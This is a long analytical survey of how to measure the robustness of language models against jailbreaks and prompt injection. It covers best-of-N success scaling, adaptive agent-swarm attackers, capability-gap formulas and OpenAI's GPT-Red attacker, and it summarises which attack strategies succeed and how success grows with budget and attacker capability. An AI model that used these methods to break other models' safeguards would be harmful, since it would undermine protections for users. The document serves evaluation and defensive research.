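Static attacks have since lost most of their value as tests. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team, report that these attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. Even attacks that people wrote for a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time when evaluators reuse them on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

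*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin and colleagues) describes an adaptive attacker built from 16 AI agents that share notes and see each other's best attempts. The attacker's strongest version succeeded in 34% of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, though versions built on weaker models did worse. The attackers were trying to trigger harmless but irrelevant actions, and the researchers had switched off the defences that Google puts around its models, so the 34% is not a rate of real harm. But the result does show that a model can be close to perfect against reused attacks and still fail often against new ones.

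Some developers now say openly that their robustness results cover only static attacks. *RAISED* (2026), a training defence for AI agents, limits its robustness claim to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. Its developers also tried an adaptive attacker, but it never got a signal it could learn from, so they didn't count its failure as evidence of robustness. That seems right, because an attacker that can't tell its better attempts from its worse ones isn't really adapting.

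### The case for a generous budget

An adaptive attacker needs computation to generate attempts and needs queries to test them, so the evaluator must decide how much of each to allow. Nasr and colleagues allow a lot, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. If the evaluator caps the attacker's computation, a good result could come from the defence or from the cap, and a low enough cap makes almost any defence look robust. Nasr and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle and to the related convention in computer security that the attacker has ample computing power.

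Real attackers have limited budgets. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *AutoPI* that they also rarely know the details of the system under attack, and that every failed attempt risks detection. The paper's automated attacker knows the user's exact task and can try many times, so they warn that its success rates do not estimate the risk in the wild. They use this stronger attacker anyway because, once a model resists most ready-made attacks, a weaker one would succeed too rarely to provide a useful measurement.

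Nasr and colleagues reply that the computation needed for an attack can protect a system, but only if the amount is large enough. Breaking a good cipher would take more computation than any existing technology can supply. A defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) running for 24 hours has no such protection. Assuming a rented GPU costs $3 an hour, 64 of them would cost about $4,600 for a day. The novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who has up to $30,000 to spend, could afford that several times over.

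This answer works well for computation but less well for queries, because anyone with money can rent more GPUs, while the provider sees every query and may close the account. However, the search attack needed few queries. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model, and more queries usually brought little improvement after the first 100 or 200. The dispute about unlimited budgets therefore hardly matters for most of these defences, since an attacker could break them in an afternoon if the provider didn't intervene.

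Where the budget does affect the success rate, evaluators can report the rate at several budgets so that readers can find the one that fits the attacker they worry about. Damianakis and Psounis recommend stating the attempt budget behind every figure, and they plot their own results against it. Kurakin and colleagues report that their strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within the full 320. The first figure alone would understate the risk from an attacker who can make 320 queries.

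### From one attempt to a thousand

For $N$ independent attempts that each have the same chance of success $p$, the earlier 4% example generalises to

$$P(N) = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose an attempt gets past the safeguard 0.1% of the time. Testers who make 25 attempts per request would succeed on about 2.5% of requests, and many developers would be pleased with that result. With 1,000 attempts per request, the success rate rises to $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, and with about 3,000 it reaches 95%. An attacker with a script can make 3,000 attempts without much trouble if nobody stops them.

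Real attempts don't fit the formula exactly, because requests differ in difficulty, attempts that reuse the same wording tend to fail together, attackers learn from their failures, and providers ban accounts. The 63% is therefore only a reference point, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

Unequal difficulty, which distinguished the three imaginary safeguards earlier, also lowers the success rate here. If the average chance of success per attempt is still 0.1% but varies between requests according to one plausible distribution (a Beta distribution whose first parameter is 0.4), 1,000 attempts per request succeed on about 39% of requests, compared with 63% if all requests were equally difficult. The attacker succeeds on the easy requests early, then uses most of the attempts on requests that almost never succeed.

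Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the chances of success on different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They estimate the parameters from a small number $n$ of attempts per request and then predict the attack success rate (ASR) at a larger number $N$:

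$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1 - \text{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is smaller when more requests are nearly impossible, and a smaller $\alpha$ means that extra attempts raise the success rate more slowly. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the formula predicts that 84% will succeed within 1,000. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, it predicts only 68%.

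Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate directly into the formula for independent attempts gave an average error of 12.04 points, because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

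They also found that the better attack can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request did worse on a single attempt than one that uses a specially trained attacker model. By 15 attempts the random attack was ahead, and at 1,000 it had succeeded on about 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker, with the same judge scoring both. A red team that chose its attack by single-attempt success would have picked the weaker one for a long test.

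Researchers disagree about the exact shape of these curves. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced the random attack and found that its success followed a power law, $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, which allowed forecasts from a tenth as many samples. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent drifts as the budget grows. In Biroli's model, very hard requests are rarer than a power law implies, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would understate a persistent attacker's success. Biroli fitted this model to at most 100 variations of each request and extrapolated to 10,000, using five open-weight language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

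Biroli also distinguishes between attempts that use a new variation of the request and attempts that ask for another response to the same one. Responses to the same variation share whatever makes that variation weak or strong, so ten of them help the attacker less than one response to each of ten variations. Asking for a few repeats can still use computation more efficiently.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) describe a faster kind of growth in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. In their analysis, the share of requests that survive $k$ attempts behaves like

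$$1 - \text{ASR}(k) \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}.$$

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and success grows slowly. If the attack is strong enough to give even the safest request some minimum chance of failure, $\mu$ is positive and the number of requests not yet broken falls exponentially. Halder and colleagues saw this exponential pattern in a small Llama model under a strong attack, but not in a stronger OpenAI model. Biroli thinks the exponential part may be a side effect of small test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the attack has succeeded on all the others, the pattern depends only on that request's fixed chance of failure.

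The disagreement hardly affects a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000, which Feng and colleagues could check, but it could badly affect a forecast to a million. These curves are also not a safe guide to adaptive attackers, because they all treat attempts as repeated draws. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that build on earlier attempts.

### Attackers who learn from their failures

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by adapting to the target in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference. In each of its 21 scenarios, an AI agent must do a task such as protecting a password or judging a submitted paper fairly. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender, with five contests per scenario for each pairing, or 945 in all. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and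 the responses to them. The defender started afresh each round.

| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15, so even the higher figures depend on where the researchers stopped. (The abstract in the ICML listing has slightly higher final figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

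An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed more often than an attacker with one, even without learning anything between attempts. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, in which all attackers had 15 attempts but only some could see what had happened earlier. Those with the history won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none of 36. The numbers are small, but a gap that size would be very unlikely if attempts were independent draws and the history made no difference.

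The jump from round 1 to round 15 is probably larger here than it would be on an arbitrary set of tasks. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios partly so that successes could emerge over several rounds, which tends to remove tasks where attacks succeed immediately. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern with automated jailbreaks. With one method that refines its attacks step by step, 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, and by the third step further refinement was adding much less. Attackers find easy weaknesses quickly, so extra rounds matter most when the developer has already fixed those weaknesses, as the developer of a good safeguard hopes to have done.

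Attackers can also carry lessons from one test case to the next, which a budget stated per request doesn't account for. Kurakin and colleagues ran their strongest attacker against Gemini 3.8 Flash twice, each time with no prior strategies and 150 queries per scenario. It succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it started fresh in each one, and in 95% when it could save successful strategies and reuse them later. By the last scenario, it was drawing on experience from 99 others. A real attacker would keep notes too, so the second figure seems more realistic for anyone who plans to attack more than once.

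Attacks work less well on models other than the one they first succeeded against. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them unchanged. The replays worked 67% of the time on the original model and 12% of the time on the other two. A static test consists of attacks that worked on other targets, so it starts with roughly this disadvantage.

Memory can also help the defender. In another control, attackers won 57% of contests against a defender that started afresh each round and 31% against one that remembered earlier rounds. When the evaluators told the attacker to use the continuing conversation, its success fell to 15%. These are again small samples from three scenarios, but they suggest that a provider who links a user's attempts has an advantage over one who judges each message alone, and that evaluators should state which kind of provider they are simulating.

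### Measuring the budget in computation

Attempts are a convenient unit for measuring an attacker's budget, but one attempt can take far more resources than another. An attacker might paste in a sentence from a forum or run an attacker model for an hour to produce a single message. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares 11 jailbreak attacks at equal numbers of calls to the target and finds that their ranking changes with the budget and that some simple attacks are competitive. It notes that counting calls leaves out the length of the messages, the price and the human work of writing templates.

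Several groups have therefore tried to compare attacks by the computation they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) did this for four kinds of jailbreak in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. Success rose with computation and then levelled off, and attacks that used a model to rewrite prompts tended to achieve more per FLOP than attacks that optimised the text mathematically. This difference fits the advice of Nasr and colleagues to work directly on the wording.

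*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots risk against computation for ten models and three kinds of attack. Larger models were harder to break with gradient attacks, but size made little difference against ready-made templates, which need much less computation. An attacker could also reduce the computation needed for a gradient attack by preparing it on a different model. Within a single model, the computation needed varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. An average over categories could therefore hide how little computation an attacker needs to elicit one of the worst harms.

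Counting computation can also miss work done before the attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that looking up a finished jailbreak in a table would count as zero FLOPs, however much work went into finding it. The same problem arises with attackers trained in advance. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested two such attackers with a small, matched training budget and then with the larger budgets their developers had published. Both did better against nearly every defence with the larger budget. When Damianakis and Psounis included training in their count, their own untrained attacker used 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, and its three rivals used between 2.9 and 14.5.

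Whether to include preparation in the attacker's budget depends on whether the attacker is finding a jailbreak or copying one. The smartcard scheme separates the two. Applying that split to budgets would mean reporting both the computation and queries the red team used before its first success and the much smaller amount someone outside the team would need to repeat the attack.

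## When the target model is more capable than the red team

A bigger budget helps an attacker only if the attacker can think of an attack that will work. A red team that reasons less well or writes less persuasively than its target may run out of ideas long before it uses up its attempts. Researchers call testing a more capable model weak-to-strong red teaming. It could become the normal situation for human testers, because models improve every few months, much faster than people do.

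*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) measures how much the capability gap between attacker and target matters. The gap is the attacker's general capability minus the target's on a common scale, so it is negative when the target is more capable.

### More than 600 attacker-target pairs

Panfilov and colleagues used language models as red-teamers because it would be very hard to recruit humans at 22 measured levels of ability. They removed the refusals from 22 models so that a refusal to attack wouldn't be mistaken for an inability to attack. They then tested these attackers against 29 targets, which gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs across different model families, sizes and capability levels.

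The attackers used four jailbreak methods that imitate human red-teamers. Each had 50 harmful requests and up to 25 attempts at each request, which counted as a success if any attempt worked. Capability meant the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, as a fraction between 0 and 1.

More capable models were better attackers on average, but attack success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. An attacker that did well against weaker models could therefore look almost harmless against a stronger one, even with the same methods and number of attempts.

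Attack success also correlated with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are, because those abilities make a model a better attacker. The correlation is only suggestive, because models that do well on one part of an exam usually do well on the others, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge of psychology itself helps.

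### From a capability gap to a success rate

The formula starts by putting both MMLU-Pro scores on a different scale. Equal steps in score don't represent equal steps in capability, because no score can exceed 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 0.85 to 0.90 removes a third of them. The logit function allows for this by stretching the ends of the scale:

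$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the logit scale, the step from 0.50 to 0.55 is 0.20 and the step from 0.85 to 0.90 is 0.46. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t).$$

The attack success rate can't go above 1 either, so it gets the same treatment. Panfilov and colleagues then fit a straight line for a given target:

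$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\delta + b$$

The constant $b$ determines how often an attacker succeeds when it is as capable as the target. The slope $k$ determines how quickly success changes as the capability gap widens. The median fit has $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$.

Take a target that scores 0.85 and an attacker that scores 0.62. Their logits are 1.735 and 0.490, so the gap is −1.245. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.94. Converting this back into a proportion gives

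$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2.94}} \approx 0.05.$$

The attacker should succeed on about 5% of requests. The same calculation for other attackers gives:

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted success against a target scoring 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −2.14 | 1% |
| 0.62 | −1.25 | 5% |
| 0.75 | −0.64 | 13% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 50% |

Every row tests the same safeguard, and only the red team differs. A developer whose red team scored 0.62 could honestly report a success rate of 5%, while a competitor with an identical model and a better red team could report 31%. A reader who didn't know the red teams differed would probably conclude that the first model was about six times as safe.

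The table also shows what could happen to a single model after release. If the best attacker available to the public improves from 0.62 to 0.85, the predicted success rate rises from 5% to 31%, even with the same safeguard. This is why Panfilov and colleagues warn that increasingly capable open-weight models raise the risk to systems already in use.

The median fit predicts some individual targets poorly. Early Llama models were harder to jailbreak than their modest scores suggest, presumably because of how Meta trained them to refuse. Low predictions are also hard to check with 50 requests, because each success changes the success rate by two percentage points. Predictions of 1% and 5% differ by only about two successes.

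The value of $b$ also depends on the judge. Across all the attacks and models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the judge that looked only for refusal phrases gave an average success rate of 68.3%, and the strictest method gave 20.0%. On the logit scale the difference is 2.15, which happens to equal the effect of replacing the attacker at 0.62 with the one at 0.85. A $b$ estimated with one judge therefore shouldn't go into a forecast for an evaluation that uses another.

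### The same trend in prompt injection

The closest thing to a replication in 2026 tested prompt injection instead of jailbreaking. Kurakin and colleagues built versions of their 16-agent swarm, described earlier, on models of increasing general capability and ran them against the same seven targets. Each version had the same 100 scenarios and 150 queries per scenario. A program checked whether the target had taken almost exactly the action the attacker wanted, so no judge had to decide what counted as harmful.

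The last column below shows how much the logit of the success rate increases when Gemini 4 Argon replaces Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Increase in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 97% | 99% | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 99% | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 1.9 |
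| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | Undefined |

These figures support the idea that more capable models are better attackers, and they also allow a rough check of the formula's shape. If $k$ is the same for every target, changing the attacker should change the logit by the same amount for each one. The increase is between 1.8 and 2.2 logits for five of the six targets where it can be calculated. In percentage points the increases vary much more, with 48 against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 4 against Kimi K3. Some of the agreement in logits must be luck, since a success rate of 99% means that the attacker failed on only one scenario.

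The capability gap explains differences between targets much less well. When a model attacks itself the gap is zero, so a formula with one fixed $b$ predicts the same success rate for every model. But Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded against itself in 83% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 18%, 3.8 Flash in 27% and Argon in 13%. The differences between these models' defences must come from something other than the gap, such as how Google trained them to treat instructions in untrusted text.

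Results for the three open-weight targets, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, support the same point. Kurakin and colleagues note that these models do well on standard capability tests but are remarkably poor at resisting prompt injection. Even the weakest attacker succeeded against them more than 90% of the time.

### Larger models that are easier to attack

Some evidence from 2025 suggests that more capable targets can be easier to attack. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) compared models of different sizes within five families and found that the larger models were easier to jailbreak in every family except Llama 3. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) tested an attack that exploits the target's own reasoning and found that larger versions were more vulnerable by about 8 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the set of requests.

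Both papers give similar explanations. A larger model is better at following instructions, including an attacker's, so it can be easier to attack if the developer gives models of every size the same safety training.

This disagreement affects how to interpret the results from Panfilov and colleagues. Their target models differed in capability, but also in who made them, when they were made, and how much work went into their refusals. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had better safety training. Comparing models of different sizes within a family removes much of this problem, provided the developer trained them all in the same way. In that comparison, capability alone seems to offer little protection against at least some attacks.

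There is good evidence that weak attackers miss attacks that would succeed, because when only the attacker changes, the target's safety training can't explain the difference in results. The evidence that a target becomes safer just by becoming more capable is much weaker.

A newer model isn't always harder to attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the newest target, Fable 5.1, was the least robust. Across the two kinds of attack used on all three targets, 8.19% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5. Most of the weakness appeared under a simple attack that makes one persuasive attempt and doesn't adapt to the reply. It succeeded 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.42% of the time against Fable 5.

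### General capability and skill at attacking

MMLU-Pro measures whether a model can answer exam questions, which is only loosely related to whether it can manipulate another model. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) gives an example, in which four reasoning models tried to jailbreak nine targets in ten-turn conversations. Qwen3 235B, a large model, generally failed because it kept explaining its strategy to the target. Grok 3 Mini, as its name suggests a smaller version of its developer's model, kept pressing for more harmful detail after a target had started to comply.

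Attackers can also do far better than their general capability would suggest. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough for consumer hardware. The copies shared a memory of successful attacks and evolved new ones from them over 15 rounds. They made 225 attacks on each of two vastly more capable models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A person who read the apparently successful responses found usable harmful content in 45.8% of the attacks on GPT-4o and in none of those on Claude.

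The attackers were the same in both cases, so almost all of the difference must come from the targets. Based on the capability gap alone, one would have expected this red team to fail against both. The study is limited to three harmful tasks, and one person checked each response once. But three automated graders also found GPT-4o much more vulnerable than Claude, so the broad result probably doesn't depend on that person's judgement.

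A small model in a well-designed system can be a much stronger attacker than the same model alone. Riegler and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate test on software. A pipeline built around a 1.2-billion-parameter model found all nine weaknesses that they had planted in a program. Without the hand-made components, the model pointed to the right line of code for two of the weaknesses and didn't find any by making the program crash. The model's MMLU-Pro score would have been the same with or without those components, so evaluators who want to use a capability gap should measure the whole attacking system.

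Training has a similar effect. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained specifically for red teaming by having it play against defending models. There is no reason to expect a general-knowledge exam to reflect that practice.

A test of offensive skill might be a better scale. Kurakin and colleagues compared five attackers' success against Gemini 4 Argon with their scores on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. Argon itself had the highest score, 87.4%, and succeeded in 13% of scenarios. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, and each succeeded in about 3%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored below 25% and succeeded in 1% or less. This pattern is promising, but five models are too few to show that ExploitBench would predict attack success better than a general test.

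### The forecast for human red-teamers

If attack success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, and human ability stays roughly constant, then human red-teamers should succeed less often as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues forecast this, but say only that such attackers "may become ineffective" against future models. If a person's ability as an attacker were equivalent to an MMLU-Pro score of 0.85, then under the median fit that person would succeed on 31% of requests against a target scoring 0.85, 17% at 0.90, 5% at 0.95 and 1% at 0.98.

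The weakest step in this calculation is giving the human red-teamer an MMLU-Pro score. The exam is a crude proxy for red-teaming skill, since a gifted jailbreaker might do badly on it and a professor might do well without knowing how to deceive a chatbot. The formula comes entirely from models attacking models, and no experiment has shown that people with higher MMLU-Pro scores are better at jailbreaking, let alone that they would fall on the same curve.

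People also don't usually attack alone. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, one success among hundreds of entrants was enough to beat a defence, so a decline in the average person's success rate might matter little to a provider.

Another limitation is that current frontier models nearly saturate MMLU-Pro, so two models with almost the same score may differ greatly in what they can do. The logit scale makes this worse because it magnifies small differences near 1. An attacker at 0.88 facing a target at 0.90 has a predicted success rate of 24%. If the scores were swapped, the prediction would be 39%. A two-point change in each score, which could result from different wording in the test instructions, would therefore move the forecast by 15 points. This makes the formula unreliable for the most capable models, which are the ones evaluators most want forecasts for.

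The direct evidence about human red teamers is mixed. Kurakin and colleagues think human red teaming may be close to saturation, but they base this on the low success of reused competition attacks. Those results show that old human attacks no longer work well, but they don't show that people can no longer write effective new ones.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that human judgement still improved jailbreaks as of August 2026. Jailbreaks assembled by experts succeeded more often against every model than jailbreaks from a random search over the same set of techniques, mainly because the experts concentrated on a few effective techniques.

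However, human expertise typically added most where the safeguards were already weakest against random search, which is roughly what one would expect if expertise loses its value as safeguards improve. Random search is also a weak baseline. Comparing experts with the best available attacking model, on the same targets and with the same budget, would test the forecast much better.

The forecast seems plausible for an unaided person who has to find a new jailbreak against a model far more capable than they are. It is less convincing for organised groups or people with good tools. The formula's numbers shouldn't be taken as predictions in either case.

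### Attacks found on weaker models

A weak attacker can practise on a smaller model that is less capable than itself, and then try the attacks that work there on the stronger target. The formula doesn't account for this because it covers only direct attempts on the target.

A rough calculation suggests that transferring attacks from a small model could work slightly better than attacking the large model directly. The attacker at 0.62 has a predicted success rate of 5% against a target at 0.85, and about 60% against a small model at 0.45. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on different models, 12% still worked. If that rate applied here, the attacker would succeed on about 7% of requests by transfer ($0.60 \times 0.12$). An attacker who found several different attacks for each request would have several chances for one to transfer.

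The 12% comes from attacks on three frontier models and might be quite different between a small model and a large one. The calculation is therefore only an illustration, but it suggests that a large capability gap gives less protection than the formula implies.

General strategies may carry over better than finished attacks do. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers a collection of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. With the collection, a swarm built on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against a 3.8 Flash target in 27% of scenarios, compared with 9% when it had no collection and no chance to build its own. The collection hardly helped the stronger swarm built on Argon, which succeeded in 66% of scenarios with it and 65% without, apparently because Argon could work out such strategies itself.

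*AI Security Leaderboard* also found that some of its experts' jailbreak techniques worked broadly across models and subjects, even though nobody had tuned them to a particular model or subject. A red team that is weaker than its target can therefore make up some of the difference by starting from other people's discoveries. Real attackers can do the same, so an evaluation that makes its red team start from nothing will probably understate the risk.

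### A safer target or a weaker tester

When attacks succeed less often against a developer's new model than against the old one, the target may be safer, or the red team may have become too weak to test it properly. One success rate from one red team isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. In the formula, a better safeguard lowers $b$, which reduces success even for an attacker as capable as the target. If the target has only become more capable than the red team, $\delta$ falls and $b$ stays the same.

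The Gemini results show how misleading a fixed attacker could be. An evaluator who always used Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker would have measured a success rate of 24% against 3.8 Flash and 0% against Argon, and might have concluded that Google had solved the problem. An evaluator who used each model to attack itself would have measured 27% and 13%, a real but much smaller improvement.

The zero is accurate for attackers no better than 3.6 Flash. Against them, Argon is safer than 3.8 Flash, and for some developers that may be the threat model that matters. The zero is misleading only if someone takes it to cover more capable attackers.

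Testing one target with several attackers of increasing capability can show whether the red team is the limiting factor. If success is still rising with the best attacker, a better one would probably do better still. But if every attacker scores zero, a better one might still succeed. Swarms built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash all scored 0% against Argon, while Argon scored 13% against itself. Against most other targets, replacing 3.6 Flash with Argon raised the logit of the success rate by about 2. If the same difference applied here, 3.6 Flash's underlying success rate against Argon would be roughly 2%, so it could easily have failed in all 100 scenarios.

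When no stronger attacker is available, giving the red team extra access can help. Kurakin and colleagues let a swarm built on Gemini 3.8 Flash read the target's private reasoning, which attackers normally couldn't see. The swarm's success rate against Argon rose from 0% to 8%, over half of what the Argon swarm achieved without that access. This supports the U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice to compensate for a red team's weakness by giving it more access than a real attacker would have. The extra access revealed weaknesses that the swarm would otherwise have missed, but the 8% isn't an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed.

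More computation can also help the red team. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth) found that attack success rose smoothly as the attacker's computation increased, even against models trained to resist attacks. For all the models studied, strengthening the attack was easier than offsetting it with more of this training. The paper also found signs that larger models trained this way might eventually give defenders the advantage.

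Even a weak red team can help find where a safeguard is weakest. On the two most susceptible models in *AI Security Leaderboard*, random search and expert jailbreaks ranked the weak points almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and subject. A developer could have used the random search to decide which subjects to fix first, though not to estimate how often an expert would succeed. This probably works only if the weak red team sometimes succeeds, because subjects on which it always fails can't be ranked against each other.

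## Attackers built from or assisted by frontier models

Evaluators who suspect that their red team is weaker than the target can build a stronger one from the best models available, or let human red-teamers use those models. The result depends heavily on the model, because some models refuse to help with attacks, some are specially trained for them, and some are available only inside the company that made them.

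### Five kinds of assistance

| Assistance | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|
| A public model with its safeguards on | Anyone with an account |
| The same model, jailbroken | Anyone who can find or copy a working jailbreak |
| An open-weight model with its refusals removed | Anyone who can run or rent the hardware |
| A model trained to attack | Whoever trained it, and anyone they share it with |
| A developer's internal model without refusals | The developer's staff, outsiders they invite, and thieves |

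A public model can be a capable attacker even with its safeguards on. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, reports an overall success rate of 97.14% for the four public reasoning models used as attackers in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. This figure is presumably the share of requests for which at least one attacker succeeded against at least one target. It can't be an average over attackers, because one of the four generally failed.

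An attacker who jailbreaks the assisting model can use more of its capability for as long as the jailbreak works. Jailbreaking may not take much skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 89.6% of the novices with access to AI models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This figure is only a rough guide to how many people could get this kind of help, because some of the novices may never have met a refusal and their tasks were biology problems rather than attacks on a safeguard.

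Open-weight models usually lag the best closed ones by some months, but nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Kurakin and colleagues used one, GLM-5.3, to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's surrounding defences switched on. Their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, while an existing open-source attack using the same attacking model succeeded in 2 of 80. Both rates are far below the roughly 89% that GLM-5.3 achieved within 150 queries against the same target without those defences, but the scenarios and query budgets also differed.

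Research groups rarely release models trained to attack, because they worry about misuse. Outside evaluators mostly have to train their own, which takes machine-learning skill, computation and many queries to a target.

Developers can also use internal models that don't refuse. OpenAI used one, which it calls "helpful-only", as the attacker in its early self-play experiments. The Gemini attackers in the swarm experiments were a halfway case, since Google ran them without the usual safety classifiers.

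### How OpenAI built GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an internal OpenAI model trained to attack. It followed an earlier attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that OpenAI used to find weaknesses in its browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes that earlier attacker.

According to *GPT-Red*, OpenAI trained the attacker GPT-Red by self-play, starting from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. GPT-Red attacked a varied group of defending models while they worked on ordinary tasks. OpenAI used many defenders because, in preliminary experiments with only one, attackers had often settled on a narrow set of attacks. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. As the defenders learned to resist simple attacks, GPT-Red had to find better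 ones.

The training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI describes it as the largest documented safety training run. Few attackers outside the large AI companies could afford to copy it.

OpenAI limited GPT-Red to a stated threat model. The attacker could change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a set of unprivileged files. It could usually see the user's latest message and the material it would replace, and it could query the defender a limited number of times. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these rules.

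OpenAI calls this black-box access, but GPT-Red could sometimes observe everything the defender did after an attack, and often the probabilities the defender had assigned to its words. An outside attacker who plants text on a web page would normally see neither, so GPT-Red had considerably more information than such an attacker, even though it was limited in what it could change.

### Human, prompted and trained attackers

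To compare GPT-Red with other attackers, OpenAI reused scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red write new ones.

| Attacker | Could it query the target? | Result against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human competitors | Yes | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | No | About the same as humans |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | Yes | Considerably better |
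| GPT-Red | Yes | 84% |

Comparing the three AI attackers shows fairly clearly that access alone made GPT-5.5 much more successful and that training added another large improvement. An evaluator who gives an AI red team no chance to test its attacks could badly underestimate how well the same model would do if it could test them.

The human result, 13%, is harder to interpret. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* describes 84% and 13% as shares of scenarios. But *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that competitors collectively succeeded on at least 35% of scenarios for every model tested. The 13% therefore can't be the share of scenarios that at least one person broke in the original competition. It is probably an average over human attacks, which would fit the paper's description of it as an average success rate.

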